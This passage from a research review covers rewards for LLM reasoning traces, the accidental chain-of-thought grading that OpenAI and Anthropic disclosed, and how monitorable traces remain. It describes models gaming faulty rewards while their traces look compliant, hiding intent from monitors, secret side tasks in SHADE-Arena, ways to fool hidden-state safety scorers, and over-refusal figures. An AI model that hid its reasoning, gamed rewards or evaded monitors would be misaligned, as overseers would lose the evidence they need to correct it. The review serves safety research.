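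Reasoning traces on harmless requests were 100% to 130% of their original length, so shorter reasoning does not explain the improvement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the rewards during training, and a different model, GPT-6 Luna, evaluated the results. Over-refusal increased somewhat, as the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the models answered in both modes fell by 5 to 8 points.

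### CRAFT: a safety score from hidden states

DuoAlign's judge has access only to the text the model writes. CRAFT, described by Luo, Wang and colleagues in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (March 2026), also uses the model's hidden states. It starts with traces labelled safe, unsafe or "rethink", meaning not clearly harmful but in need of reconsideration. CRAFT records the hidden state at the last token of each trace and trains a small network to place the three kinds in different regions. A second network, the scorer, converts each trace's position into a probability that the trace is safe.

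Reinforcement learning with GRPO then uses the reward

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{hidden}} + w_2\,(2p_y - 1) + w_3\,\big(1 - |p_z - p_y|\big)$$

where p_z is the safety score from the hidden state, p_y is a text judge's safety score for the answer, and the three w's are weights. R_hidden rises as the hidden state moves closer to the safe region and further from the unsafe one. The last term rewards agreement between the two safety scores.

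Suppose A and B both refuse, so p_y is 1 for each, and the scorer gives their traces p_z values of 0.9 and 0.2. The agreement term is then 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, so the safe trace scores higher. But if C also has a p_z of 0.2 and its harmful answer has a p_y of 0, its agreement is 0.8, which is higher than B's. CRAFT therefore relies on the other two terms to keep the reward for harmful answers low. Like SARA, CRAFT gives each response only one number.

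CRAFT reduced the share of harmful traces on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench from 69.0% to 5.1% in an 8B DeepSeek model and from 68.7% to 16.5% in Qwen3-4B. The strongest alternative, IPO, which trains on traces with unsafe steps corrected, reached 5.7% and 19.7%. With 100 requests, CRAFT's lead is between one and three traces. The lead was similar when Luo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Llama Guard, a text filter that was not used in the reward.

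The ablations on Qwen3-4B provide some evidence that the hidden states matter. Without the agreement term, 44.7% of traces on JailbreakBench were harmful. Without the trained hidden-state regions, which left only the reward on the answer, 53.6% were harmful. But this answer-only version is a weak baseline. Its answers had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.06 for full CRAFT, whereas answer-only training in the comparison with SARA made nearly all answers safe. The CRAFT baseline may have needed more training. Luo and colleagues also did not test a reward from a text judge that reads the trace, which would show whether using hidden states improves on reading the text.

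### The claim that superficially safe models cannot be optimal

Luo and colleagues call a model superficially safe if its answers look safe, with p_y close to 1, while p_z differs from p_y by at least some fixed amount. Their Proposition 5.1 states that at any local optimum of CRAFT's reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|p_z - p_y|\big] \le C\varepsilon$$

Here ε is a small distance by which the hidden state can move, and C depends on how sensitive the scorer is. A local optimum is a model whose reward no small change can improve. The proposition rests on three assumptions:

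- The scorer responds smoothly, and the model can shift its final hidden state slightly without changing the probability of anything it writes.
- GRPO reaches a local optimum of the total reward.
- The text judge stays the same during training.

The proof is by contradiction. If the two scores differ by more than Cε, shifting the hidden state so that p_z moves towards p_y raises the agreement term. The output stays the same, so the text judge's score does too. The model therefore was not at a local optimum.

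The shift in this argument improves the score without improving the trace. Suppose a model always writes the plan to take the phone and then refuses, with a p_z of 0.2. The shift raises p_z but leaves every word of the plan in place. Once p_z is close to 1, the model no longer meets the definition of superficially safe, but anyone who can see the trace can still read the plan. The proposition guarantees that two scores agree, so we can use it to draw conclusions about safe reasoning only if the hidden-state score is correct.

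The proof also has gaps. The first assumption allows a small shift but does not guarantee one in the required direction. Smoothness limits how quickly the score can change, but the score may hardly respond to the shift. The shift could also reduce R_hidden by more than it increases the agreement term.

The second assumption conflicts with how GRPO works. Standard GRPO makes words more or less likely according to their reward, without calculating how the reward depends on the hidden state. A shift in the hidden state that leaves all word probabilities unchanged therefore has no GRPO gradient, so training could settle on the kind of model that the proposition rules out. This limitation may help in practice, because GRPO has to raise the score by changing the model's words and cannot adjust the hidden state directly.

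### Whether the hidden-state score is right

CRAFT's scorer reads hidden states, which might contain a warning that the text does not, but it learns what counts as safe from text. A model labels its own traces, Llama Guard checks those labels, and the scorer is also trained to match a text judge. If these judges rate a trace that overlooks a risk as safe, the scorer will probably learn to do the same. A refusal after such a trace would then score well on all three reward terms.

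R_hidden also rewards traces for being close to the "rethink" region, which adds another uncertainty. In the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, the centre of the rethink traces lies 83% of the way along the line from the safe centre to the unsafe one. CRAFT's first stage tries to rearrange these regions, but if it succeeds only partly, the reward could pull some traces toward the unsafe region.

Reading just the last token is a further weakness. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared several scorers on complete responses from Qwen2.5-32B, with thresholds meant to allow 1% false alarms:

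| Scorer | Harmful responses caught | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 73.7% | 2.5% |
| Average of hidden states | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, which reads the text | 95.1% | 2.1% |

When the scorers had to flag harmful responses while the model was still writing, the last-token scorer caught 61.8% of them, and one that used a moving window of tokens caught 91.3%. These tests covered answers instead of reasoning traces, and CRAFT trains its hidden-state regions differently, so the exact rates may not apply to it. But they suggest that CRAFT should try averaging over the trace. Hidden-state scorers needed much less compute than text monitors, which is an advantage during training, but Guan and colleagues found them less accurate overall.

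The papers also did not test their scorers on a model trained to get high scores from them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested CRAFT against attacks designed to fool its hidden-state scorer.

### Labelling cost, context and exploitation

None of the three methods needs people to label steps, but they differ in the work they do require. AURA collects its labels once and can use the same grader with many models. DuoAlign needs a judge throughout training. One pass over its 3,000 safety prompts produces 24,000 responses, and the judge has to assess half of them both with and without the trace. CRAFT's scorer takes little compute per response, but each model family needs its own scorer because hidden states differ so much between families.

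| | AURA | DuoAlign | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scorer sees | Scene, question, earlier steps and current step | Whole trace and answer | Hidden state at the end of the trace |
| What it returns | Two scores per step | A verdict on the answer and one on the whole response | One probability |
| How hard anyone has optimised against it | Choosing the best of eight responses | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

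Many steps cannot be judged out of context. "The phone charges in the kitchen overnight" is innocent unless the user has asked how to read a flatmate's messages. AURA's grader can take the request into account, but it scores each step without access to later ones, so it cannot distinguish a plan the model will follow from one it will reject. DuoAlign's judge has access to the end of the trace but does not identify which passage was harmful. The last hidden state can in principle reflect the entire trace, but the scorer's single probability does not show what caused it.

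AURA's scores would be the riskiest to use as a training reward without new labels. Because the labels count warnings as dangerous, a model could raise its score by no longer mentioning risks, which would teach it to reason without considering them. It could also add harmless steps so that a dangerous one counts for less in the average. Padding works less well against DuoAlign's judge, but the judge checks for harmful content, not whether the model understands the risk. A trace that discusses only phone menus and ends in a refusal would earn the full +0.6.

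A model trained with CRAFT might learn to end every trace with a sentence that produces a safe-looking hidden state. The plan to take the phone already ends with "But this invades someone's privacy, so I should decline." Researchers could test for this weakness by adding such a sentence to harmful traces and measuring how much p_z rises.

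## OpenAI and Anthropic: reasoning graded by accident

The main objection to rewarding traces is that a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning, for example by ending every trace with a reassuring sentence, while behaving as before. Its trace then stops being useful evidence of what it is about to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to prevent graders from seeing traces for this reason, but in 2026 both disclosed that they had graded some by mistake.

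### Why grading can spoil the evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, explains why an ungraded reasoning trace is informative. Reinforcement learning shapes the trace only indirectly, by rewarding answers that the trace helps produce. The trace may therefore contain things that a grader would punish in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 60% of the time, and cheating passes 95% of the time. The developer then adds a trace grader that deducts 0.5 points whenever the trace mentions cheating.

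| Behaviour | Average reward from the tests | Average reward with the trace grader |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cheating that the trace mentions | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Cheating that the trace does not mention | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the trace grader, honest work earns more reward than openly planned cheating, but cheating that the trace doesn't mention still earns the most. If no program could cheat the tests, the model would have no reason to try. The objection is therefore strongest when the answer grader is weak, which is also when a developer most needs the trace.

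*The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI reported that directly optimizing traces may improve performance in the short run but does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against strong optimization pressure on the traces of its most capable reasoning models.

Ungraded traces have proved useful for monitoring. An OpenAI monitor that read a coding agent's traces, actions and outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

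### OpenAI's disclosure

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT [chain-of-thought] grading" that affected released models, even though its policy is to "avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL [reinforcement learning]". Its president, Brockman (2026), reposted the announcement.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when reasoning traces are graded. A scan of past training runs showed that in some of them, the language models that scored responses could see the traces. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

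Because the grading was accidental, the pressure on the traces depended on how much a grader's scores changed when it saw them. OpenAI found no measurable change. A grader that saw the trace agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI graded traces on purpose, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

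### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that news of the grading would, on its own, have raised concern about deploying these models, but that the evidence removed 80% of that increase.

The remaining concern is partly about scale. If two graders that never see the trace disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect from seeing the trace. A 1% effect on 1.5% of trajectories is 0.015% of the training. Redwood Research guesses that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the effect could have reached 1.5 billion of them. That could be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

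A rare effect would be even harder to detect. Suppose the grader marked down only trajectories that mentioned a misaligned goal, and these made up 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar concerns.

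Such a model might still reveal a harmful action in its trace while attempting it, so a monitor could probably stop the action. The greater loss would be to research, because the developer would have less evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models trained on its outputs could also develop the same problem.

Accepting OpenAI's analysis also requires some trust. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but it keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret. The reviewer judged that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively. OpenAI (2026) lists planned fixes, including real-time detection of trace grading, stress tests of monitorability and better internal checks before release.

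### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic had disclosed a larger error a month earlier, in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Because of a technical fault, reward code could see the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Some filters that selected examples for imitation also had access to traces from earlier models. Anthropic states that, apart from these two exceptions, it does not train against any monitoring of traces or of a model's internal activations.

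The error affected office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the traces reached preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic had made similar errors before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one near the end of Opus 4.6's training, which affected less than 0.01% of samples. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its own traces ungraded, but OpenAI's later scan showed that some had been graded.

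In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reported further technical errors that affected "a small fraction of episodes". The company's August risk report then gave estimates for several models, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes:

| Model | Training episodes in which a grader saw the trace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
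| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, possibly because the August estimates count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. But thezvi describes the August estimates as lower bounds, and Anthropic wrote that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were fixed. Anthropic aims to reduce the share to below 0.1% with new controls, according to the investor news feed Webull.

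### How difficult the errors were to catch

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the 8% error by inspecting exactly what the graders received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance of seeing none in a sample of 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood also thinks a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the error in the earlier Opus and Sonnet models. That looks optimistic for Opus 4.6, given the August estimate of 0.2%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would miss the problem 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 1,500 episodes.

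A better check, which Redwood Research also proposes, is to change only the trace in a recorded episode and compute the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader can probably see the trace. A program can run this test on every type of task, so the test doesn't depend on finding a rare error by luck. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken one person two weeks.

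The repeated errors also weaken confidence in other safety tests. A company that can't tell whether its graders saw the traces may also fail to notice that it has trained on an evaluation. But Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk assessments did not rely much on traces, so the errors may not be typical of its safety work.

### Whether the errors made Claude harder to monitor

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one reassuring test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance, so it was not relying on the exact wording to carry information that a human reader would miss. But the test covered only mathematics, and the concern is that a model might leave an intention out of its reasoning.

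As part of assessing Mythos 5, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how well models could control their reasoning traces when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. The institute found that Mythos Preview followed such instructions 78% of the time, Mythos 5 64% and Opus 4.8 30%. A high rate means that a model could alter its trace if it tried, but does not show that it does so on its own.

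These results are in the same order as the August estimates of leaked traces (5.1%, 2.7% and 0.27%). The leaks may have caused the increase in control, but the comparison covers only three models, and the two with the most leaks are also more capable than Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported a similar increase in control for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

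Other tests gave mixed results. When Mythos 5 solved mathematics and physics problems, its traces contained the expected solution steps about as often as those of other Claude models. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it would be harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but considered it similar to Mythos Preview or slightly easier to monitor.

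According to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's risk report, the company believed by August that the leaks had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. However, Anthropic saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. Anthropic's conclusion about monitorability is more worrying than the one OpenAI reached about its own models, though Anthropic's error also affected a larger share of training.

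Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects a different main cause. He thinks Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the answer, and that this is largely why they write less of their reasoning in the trace than OpenAI's models do. Rewards on the answer could then change how they write the trace, even if no grader saw it.

### Should developers reward reasoning at all?

OpenAI and Anthropic's policy is to leave reasoning traces ungraded, keep them as evidence, and check answers and actions. By not grading the traces, the companies give up the most direct way to correct harmful reasoning that ends in a refusal.

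SARA, SAVeR² and DuoAlign reward safe traces because people read traces and because traces can shape answers, and SARA did make mismatches rarer under attack. But rewarding safe traces also gives a monitor weaker evidence of how the model will answer. Suppose that before training, a model objects to a harmful request in 90% of traces when it will go on to refuse and in 10% when it will comply. An objection then multiplies the odds of a refusal by 9. If training raises these rates to 99% and 80%, the traces look much safer, but an objection multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

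How much this matters depends on the harm. If a trace contains someone's private records or instructions for making a weapon, the text itself is dangerous, and removing it removes that danger even if the model's behaviour stays the same. But an agent's plan to cheat on a test is mainly useful as a warning. If a reward removes the plan from the trace without stopping the cheating, the developer loses the warning and is worse off. The case for penalising specific dangerous content is therefore stronger than the case for penalising bad intentions, although a model might generalise from one to the other.

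Whether to grade the trace also depends on how well the grader judges answers. A judge can usually recognise a refusal, so a model gains little by writing a safe trace and then giving harmful instructions. In long programming tasks, where a grader may miss cheating, leaving the trace ungraded seems better.

Reasoning traces can become less informative even when they are not graded. Yan and Hewitt list other possible causes of lost monitorability, including reasoning that never appears as text and the use of one model to write both the trace and the graded answer. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model can do many more tasks without writing a trace. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's traces remained legible. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra anyway,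 so bad publicity from such disclosures may not be enough to make developers preserve monitorability.

Training a model on example reasoning traces, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, avoids direct pressure from a grader. But if an earlier model wrote the examples, the new model can pick up that model's habits, including any that make it harder to monitor.

### What changes when users cannot see the trace

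Companies have less reason to reward a model's reasoning trace if users can't see it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for overseeing deployed AI, reports that OpenAI gives developers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original traces. Anthropic can show the full text or a summary, but omits both by default for its Fable and Mythos models. If users see only a summary, a company can protect them by filtering or grading that summary for dangerous content, without training the model to write the original trace differently.

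The developer of an open model does not have this option, so the case for rewarding safe traces is stronger for open models. Most of the research on trace rewards also uses open models.

Hiding traces doesn't change their effect on answers, and it makes outsiders depend on the company's own monitoring. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since competitors could train their own models on the traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw traces from internal models with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, under agreed terms.

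### Monitorability after safety training

OpenAI and Anthropic tested monitorability after accidentally grading traces. The main evaluations of RECAP, SARA, SAVeR², DuoAlign and CRAFT measured safety, refusals and general ability, but not how well a monitor could predict misbehaviour from the traces after training.

SARA's mismatch rate, DSAR, comes closest, because it is also the error rate of an observer who predicts that each answer will be as safe or harmful as its trace. For the 8B model under attack, this rate was 29.1% after RECAP and 14.7% after SARA, so by this measure SARA's traces were more predictive of the answers. But an observer who ignored the traces and always predicted a safe answer would have been wrong only 0.6% of the time after RECAP and 2.6% after SARA.

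A monitor's main job is to catch harmful answers, but DSAR does not show how many of them followed a trace labelled safe. After SARA, about 8 of the 313 answers to attacked requests (2.6%) were harmful. The published rates are consistent with all of these harmful answers following such traces, or with none.

Researchers could test this by comparing two monitors before and after training, one that sees only the model's answers and actions and one that also sees its traces. Davies and Bearman call the difference in the monitors' performance "uplift" and recommend that developers report it. If uplift fell more after SARA than after RECAP, that would be evidence that rewarding the reasoning had made the traces less useful. The test would need tasks in which a model can gain from misbehaving, because a monitor has nothing to catch when the model refuses a harmful request.

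## Faulty answer rewards: when the trace does not show the problem

Every method that rewards reasoning works only if the trace, or the hidden states behind it, contain some sign of the problem. In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt trained models on tasks that rewarded breaking the instructions, with no grader reading the traces. The models learned to break the instructions, but most of their traces still discussed how to follow them.

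### Three tasks with a faulty reward

For each task, Yan and Hewitt trained one copy of a model on a correct reward and another on a faulty one. Both copies received the same prompts, which stated what the task required, and both rewards depended only on the answer.

| Task | Correct reward | Faulty reward | Violations, correct reward | Violations, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | 1 if the answer is within the limit | 1 if it exceeds the limit | 0% | 100% |
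| Judge two responses fairly | Highest for a score of 0.5 each | Highest for 0.9 to the response by Google's Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes all tests | 1 if it passes all ten tests | 1 if it passes some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

The ranges cover three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. The word limit was generous, at 909 words for the smallest model. In the judging task, people had rated the two responses as equally good, and the prompt named the model family behind each one. On average, the models with the faulty reward violated the task's intent in 87% of responses, compared with 5% for the controls. These rates are weak evidence of how often commercial models misbehave, because the faulty rewards were deliberately extreme.

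Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then monitored the model using the prompt and the trace but not the answer. It judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task, and flagged only 18% of the violations.

In the word limit task, models mostly planned in their traces to stay within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times that long. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned in their traces which company's model had written a response. A single verdict in favor of Gemini looks like an ordinary opinion, so the bias would be obvious only to someone who compared many verdicts.

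In some training runs on the coding task, the traces contained a draft of the program, which let the monitor spot the bug. In others, the traces of the two gpt-oss models shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, did worse than Luna on the word limit and coding tasks. The two did about equally badly on judging, where the traces contained almost nothing for a better monitor to find.

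This can happen even when the prompt and the reward do not directly conflict. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the traces of two models became even less informative. The traces of gpt-oss-120b became more informative because it listed so many topics that the monitor could predict a long answer.

### Why a trace reward would have approved these responses

Suppose a developer adds a trace reward to the faulty word-limit reward. The trace reward gives one point if the trace shows an attempt to follow the instructions. The group below contains one response of each kind.

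| Trace | Answer | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, with trace reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to keep to the limit | Too long | +1 | +1.41 |
| Plans to exceed the limit | Too long | +1 | 0 |
| Plans to keep to the limit | Within the limit | −1 | 0 |
| Plans to exceed the limit | Within the limit | −1 | −1.41 |

With the trace reward, the misleading response clearly scores highest. A trace grader with Luna's judgement would have approved 82% of the violations in the experiment.

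Scoring each step separately would not help much, because a trace can list twenty topics that are each reasonable but together lead to a very long answer. A consistency score like the one in SAVeR² would penalise a plan for a short answer followed by a long one. But if consistency earned one more point, the first three responses in the table would tie at two points each, so training still would not favour the only one that follows the instructions throughout. In the judging task, a consistency check would often miss the bias, because many traces ended with the same biased scores as the answers.

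The same could happen in safety training if the answer grader misses some kinds of unsafe answers. For example, it might accept any answer that opens with an apology, even one that goes on to explain how to read the flatmate's messages. A model could learn to write such answers after traces that discuss privacy sensibly, and a trace reward would then add to their score. Improving the answer grader is the only direct fix.

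### Telling the model what the reward favours

Developers often don't know that a reward is faulty. Yan and Hewitt noticed that models mostly reason about what is in their prompts, so they tried putting a description of the reward there:

1. Train a model on the reward and save samples of its answers, with their scores, throughout training.
2. Give another language model the answers to the five prompts whose scores varied most, and ask it for eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
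3. Add each description to the prompt of an untrained copy, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train a fresh copy, with the description in the prompt for half of the responses in each group. Leave the description out when updating the weights, so that the model learns to produce the same reasoning without it.

If responses written with the description receive higher rewards, training reinforces traces in which the real aim is explicit. After this training, coding traces contained sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

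Two scores measure how informative the traces became. The simpler one tests whether the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty reward}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{correct reward})$$

A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0. The other score multiplies the share of violations flagged by a measure of how rarely the monitor flags acceptable responses. It also adjusts for violations that the control model would have committed anyway.

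| Average over tasks and models | Standard training | Training with description |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that violate the intent | 87% | 79% |
| Violations flagged | 18% | 85% |
| Score for identifying violations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Score for identifying the reward | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The scores rose by 24 percentage points in coding and 42 in the other setting. The coding gain was smaller partly because some responses that plan faulty code do not count as violations. If the program fails every test, the faulty reward is zero and the experiment does not count a violation, so flagging the response lowers the monitor's score.

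Some false alarms, however, came from an accurate description. In the judging task, the correct reward does favour a tie regardless of quality, but including this in the generated description made properly trained models look suspicious.

The method makes misbehaviour visible but does little to prevent it. Most of the fall from 87% to 79% came from one model on one task. The method also requires training the model twice. The description from the first run may be the most useful part, because a developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini regardless of quality can fix it before the second run. Descriptions can mislead here too. For one model trained on the correct coding reward, the description wrongly suggested that the reward favoured familiar-looking code over code that was merely correct.

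### Whether traces cause answers

A trace can lead to a bad answer without showing signs that it will. Yan and Hewitt took traces from the models trained with the faulty reward and had untrained copies write the answers. In the word limit task, they had set the limit so that only about 10% of a model's responses would exceed it before training. With the trained models' traces, the copies exceeded it 85% to 93% of the time. The traces therefore caused most of the long answers, although the monitor found little wrong with them. In coding, the copies committed violations only 26% to 36% of the time, so much of the faulty behaviour must have come from how the trained models wrote their answers.

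Refusals seem to depend less on the trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (ICML 2026) found that, before a model had written any visible reasoning, a simple classifier could usually predict whether the model would refuse. The classifier, called a probe, uses the model's hidden state at the first token of the trace.

The researchers collected responses to about 9,250 harmful and harmless prompts from each of four open models, and labelled each final answer as a refusal or compliance. They trained the probe on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every example. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, was at least 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would give 1. A similar classifier that saw only the first word, without the hidden state,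 did little better than guessing.

An early prediction doesn't prove that the trace is irrelevant. The answer to a simple sum is predictable from the question too, even if someone has to work it out. The full version of *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* therefore includes more direct tests. The researchers cut traces off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. If q is the share of refusals among answers from one point, they measured disagreement as the average of

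$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only the first 20% of the trace, disagreement was already below 0.2. If every cut point were equally uncertain, that would mean about 95% of answers going the same way.

Turning reasoning on or off left the majority decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where decisions changed, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones.

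The researchers also looked for places where a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of traces had such a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the answer. But the switches that had an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation occurs in these models, though rarely.

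### What this means for rewarding safer traces

Safer traces can cause safer answers. When the RECAP researchers made models continue from another model's reasoning, the answers changed substantially. But a model's own trace usually follows a decision that is already detectable at the start, so improving the later sentences may not change the answer.

If the first fifth of a trace nearly settles whether the model refuses, the remaining four fifths hardly change V(z), the average reward after that trace. On average, an answer-only reward then puts almost no pressure on what the model writes in those four fifths, including a plan for taking the flatmate's phone.

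SARA's results show that rewarding the trace alone can make answers much safer under attack. The model may write safer traces and then follow them, or training may change its early decision, which in turn changes both the trace and the answer. Giving the SARA model's traces to the original model would help distinguish these explanations. If the original model's answers became equally safe, the traces would account for most of the improvement.

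Training can change the early decision, but several existing methods mainly made models refuse more. For example, ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. RAPO, which favours traces whose safety analysis matches the level of risk, did worse on both measures in two of the four models.

The study covered only refusal, in four fairly small models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Earlier research on other reasoning tasks found that answers to hard questions are much less predictable from the first tokens than answers to easy ones. Long agent tasks may be more like those hard questions, and if so, the trace would matter more for them.

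### Illegible traces

A grader must also be able to understand the trace. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 reasoning models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' traces were more legible, so this kind of training does not always make traces so hard to read.

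DeepSeek-AI had rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language, but the model's traces were still often illegible, since a sentence can use the right language without making sense.

The illegible parts may be useful to the model. When the researchers cut traces off where legibility fell below a threshold, accuracy fell by 53%. Some of that loss could come from removing legible reasoning after the cut, but the result suggests that a developer can't simply delete the unreadable text. Traces were also less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to write more illegible reasoning than smaller ones trained the same way.

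The study considers several explanations, including hidden messages, leftover tokens that no longer serve a purpose, and side effects of training. A safety grader faces the same immediate problem in each case. Passing text it can't understand may reward a harmful plan, while failing it may penalise useful reasoning.

### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. A trace can be clear and still omit important reasoning, because a model also computes internally as it processes each token.

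The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. In the institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

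A separate test with a wider range of tasks gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

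OpenAI's research suggests that ordinary progress in models is one reason traces may not show the problem. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. It is an imperfect proxy for monitorability, since a model that can reason without a trace may still write its reasoning down. But based on this and other evidence, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

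This is less hopeful than OpenAI's December 2025 finding that two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. The company had already warned that larger models might need to write less because they do more computation per token. As a partial remedy, it found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

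Most safety decisions need far less than 40 minutes of thought. A person can see within seconds what is wrong with reading a flatmate's messages, so even older models may be able to decide such cases without writing out any reasoning. Rewarding the trace can still train such a model to write a good explanation, but that explanation may have played no part in the decision.

### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

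Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a different kind of trace reward, which depends on how much the trace reveals about the model's own answer. It uses mutual information, the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

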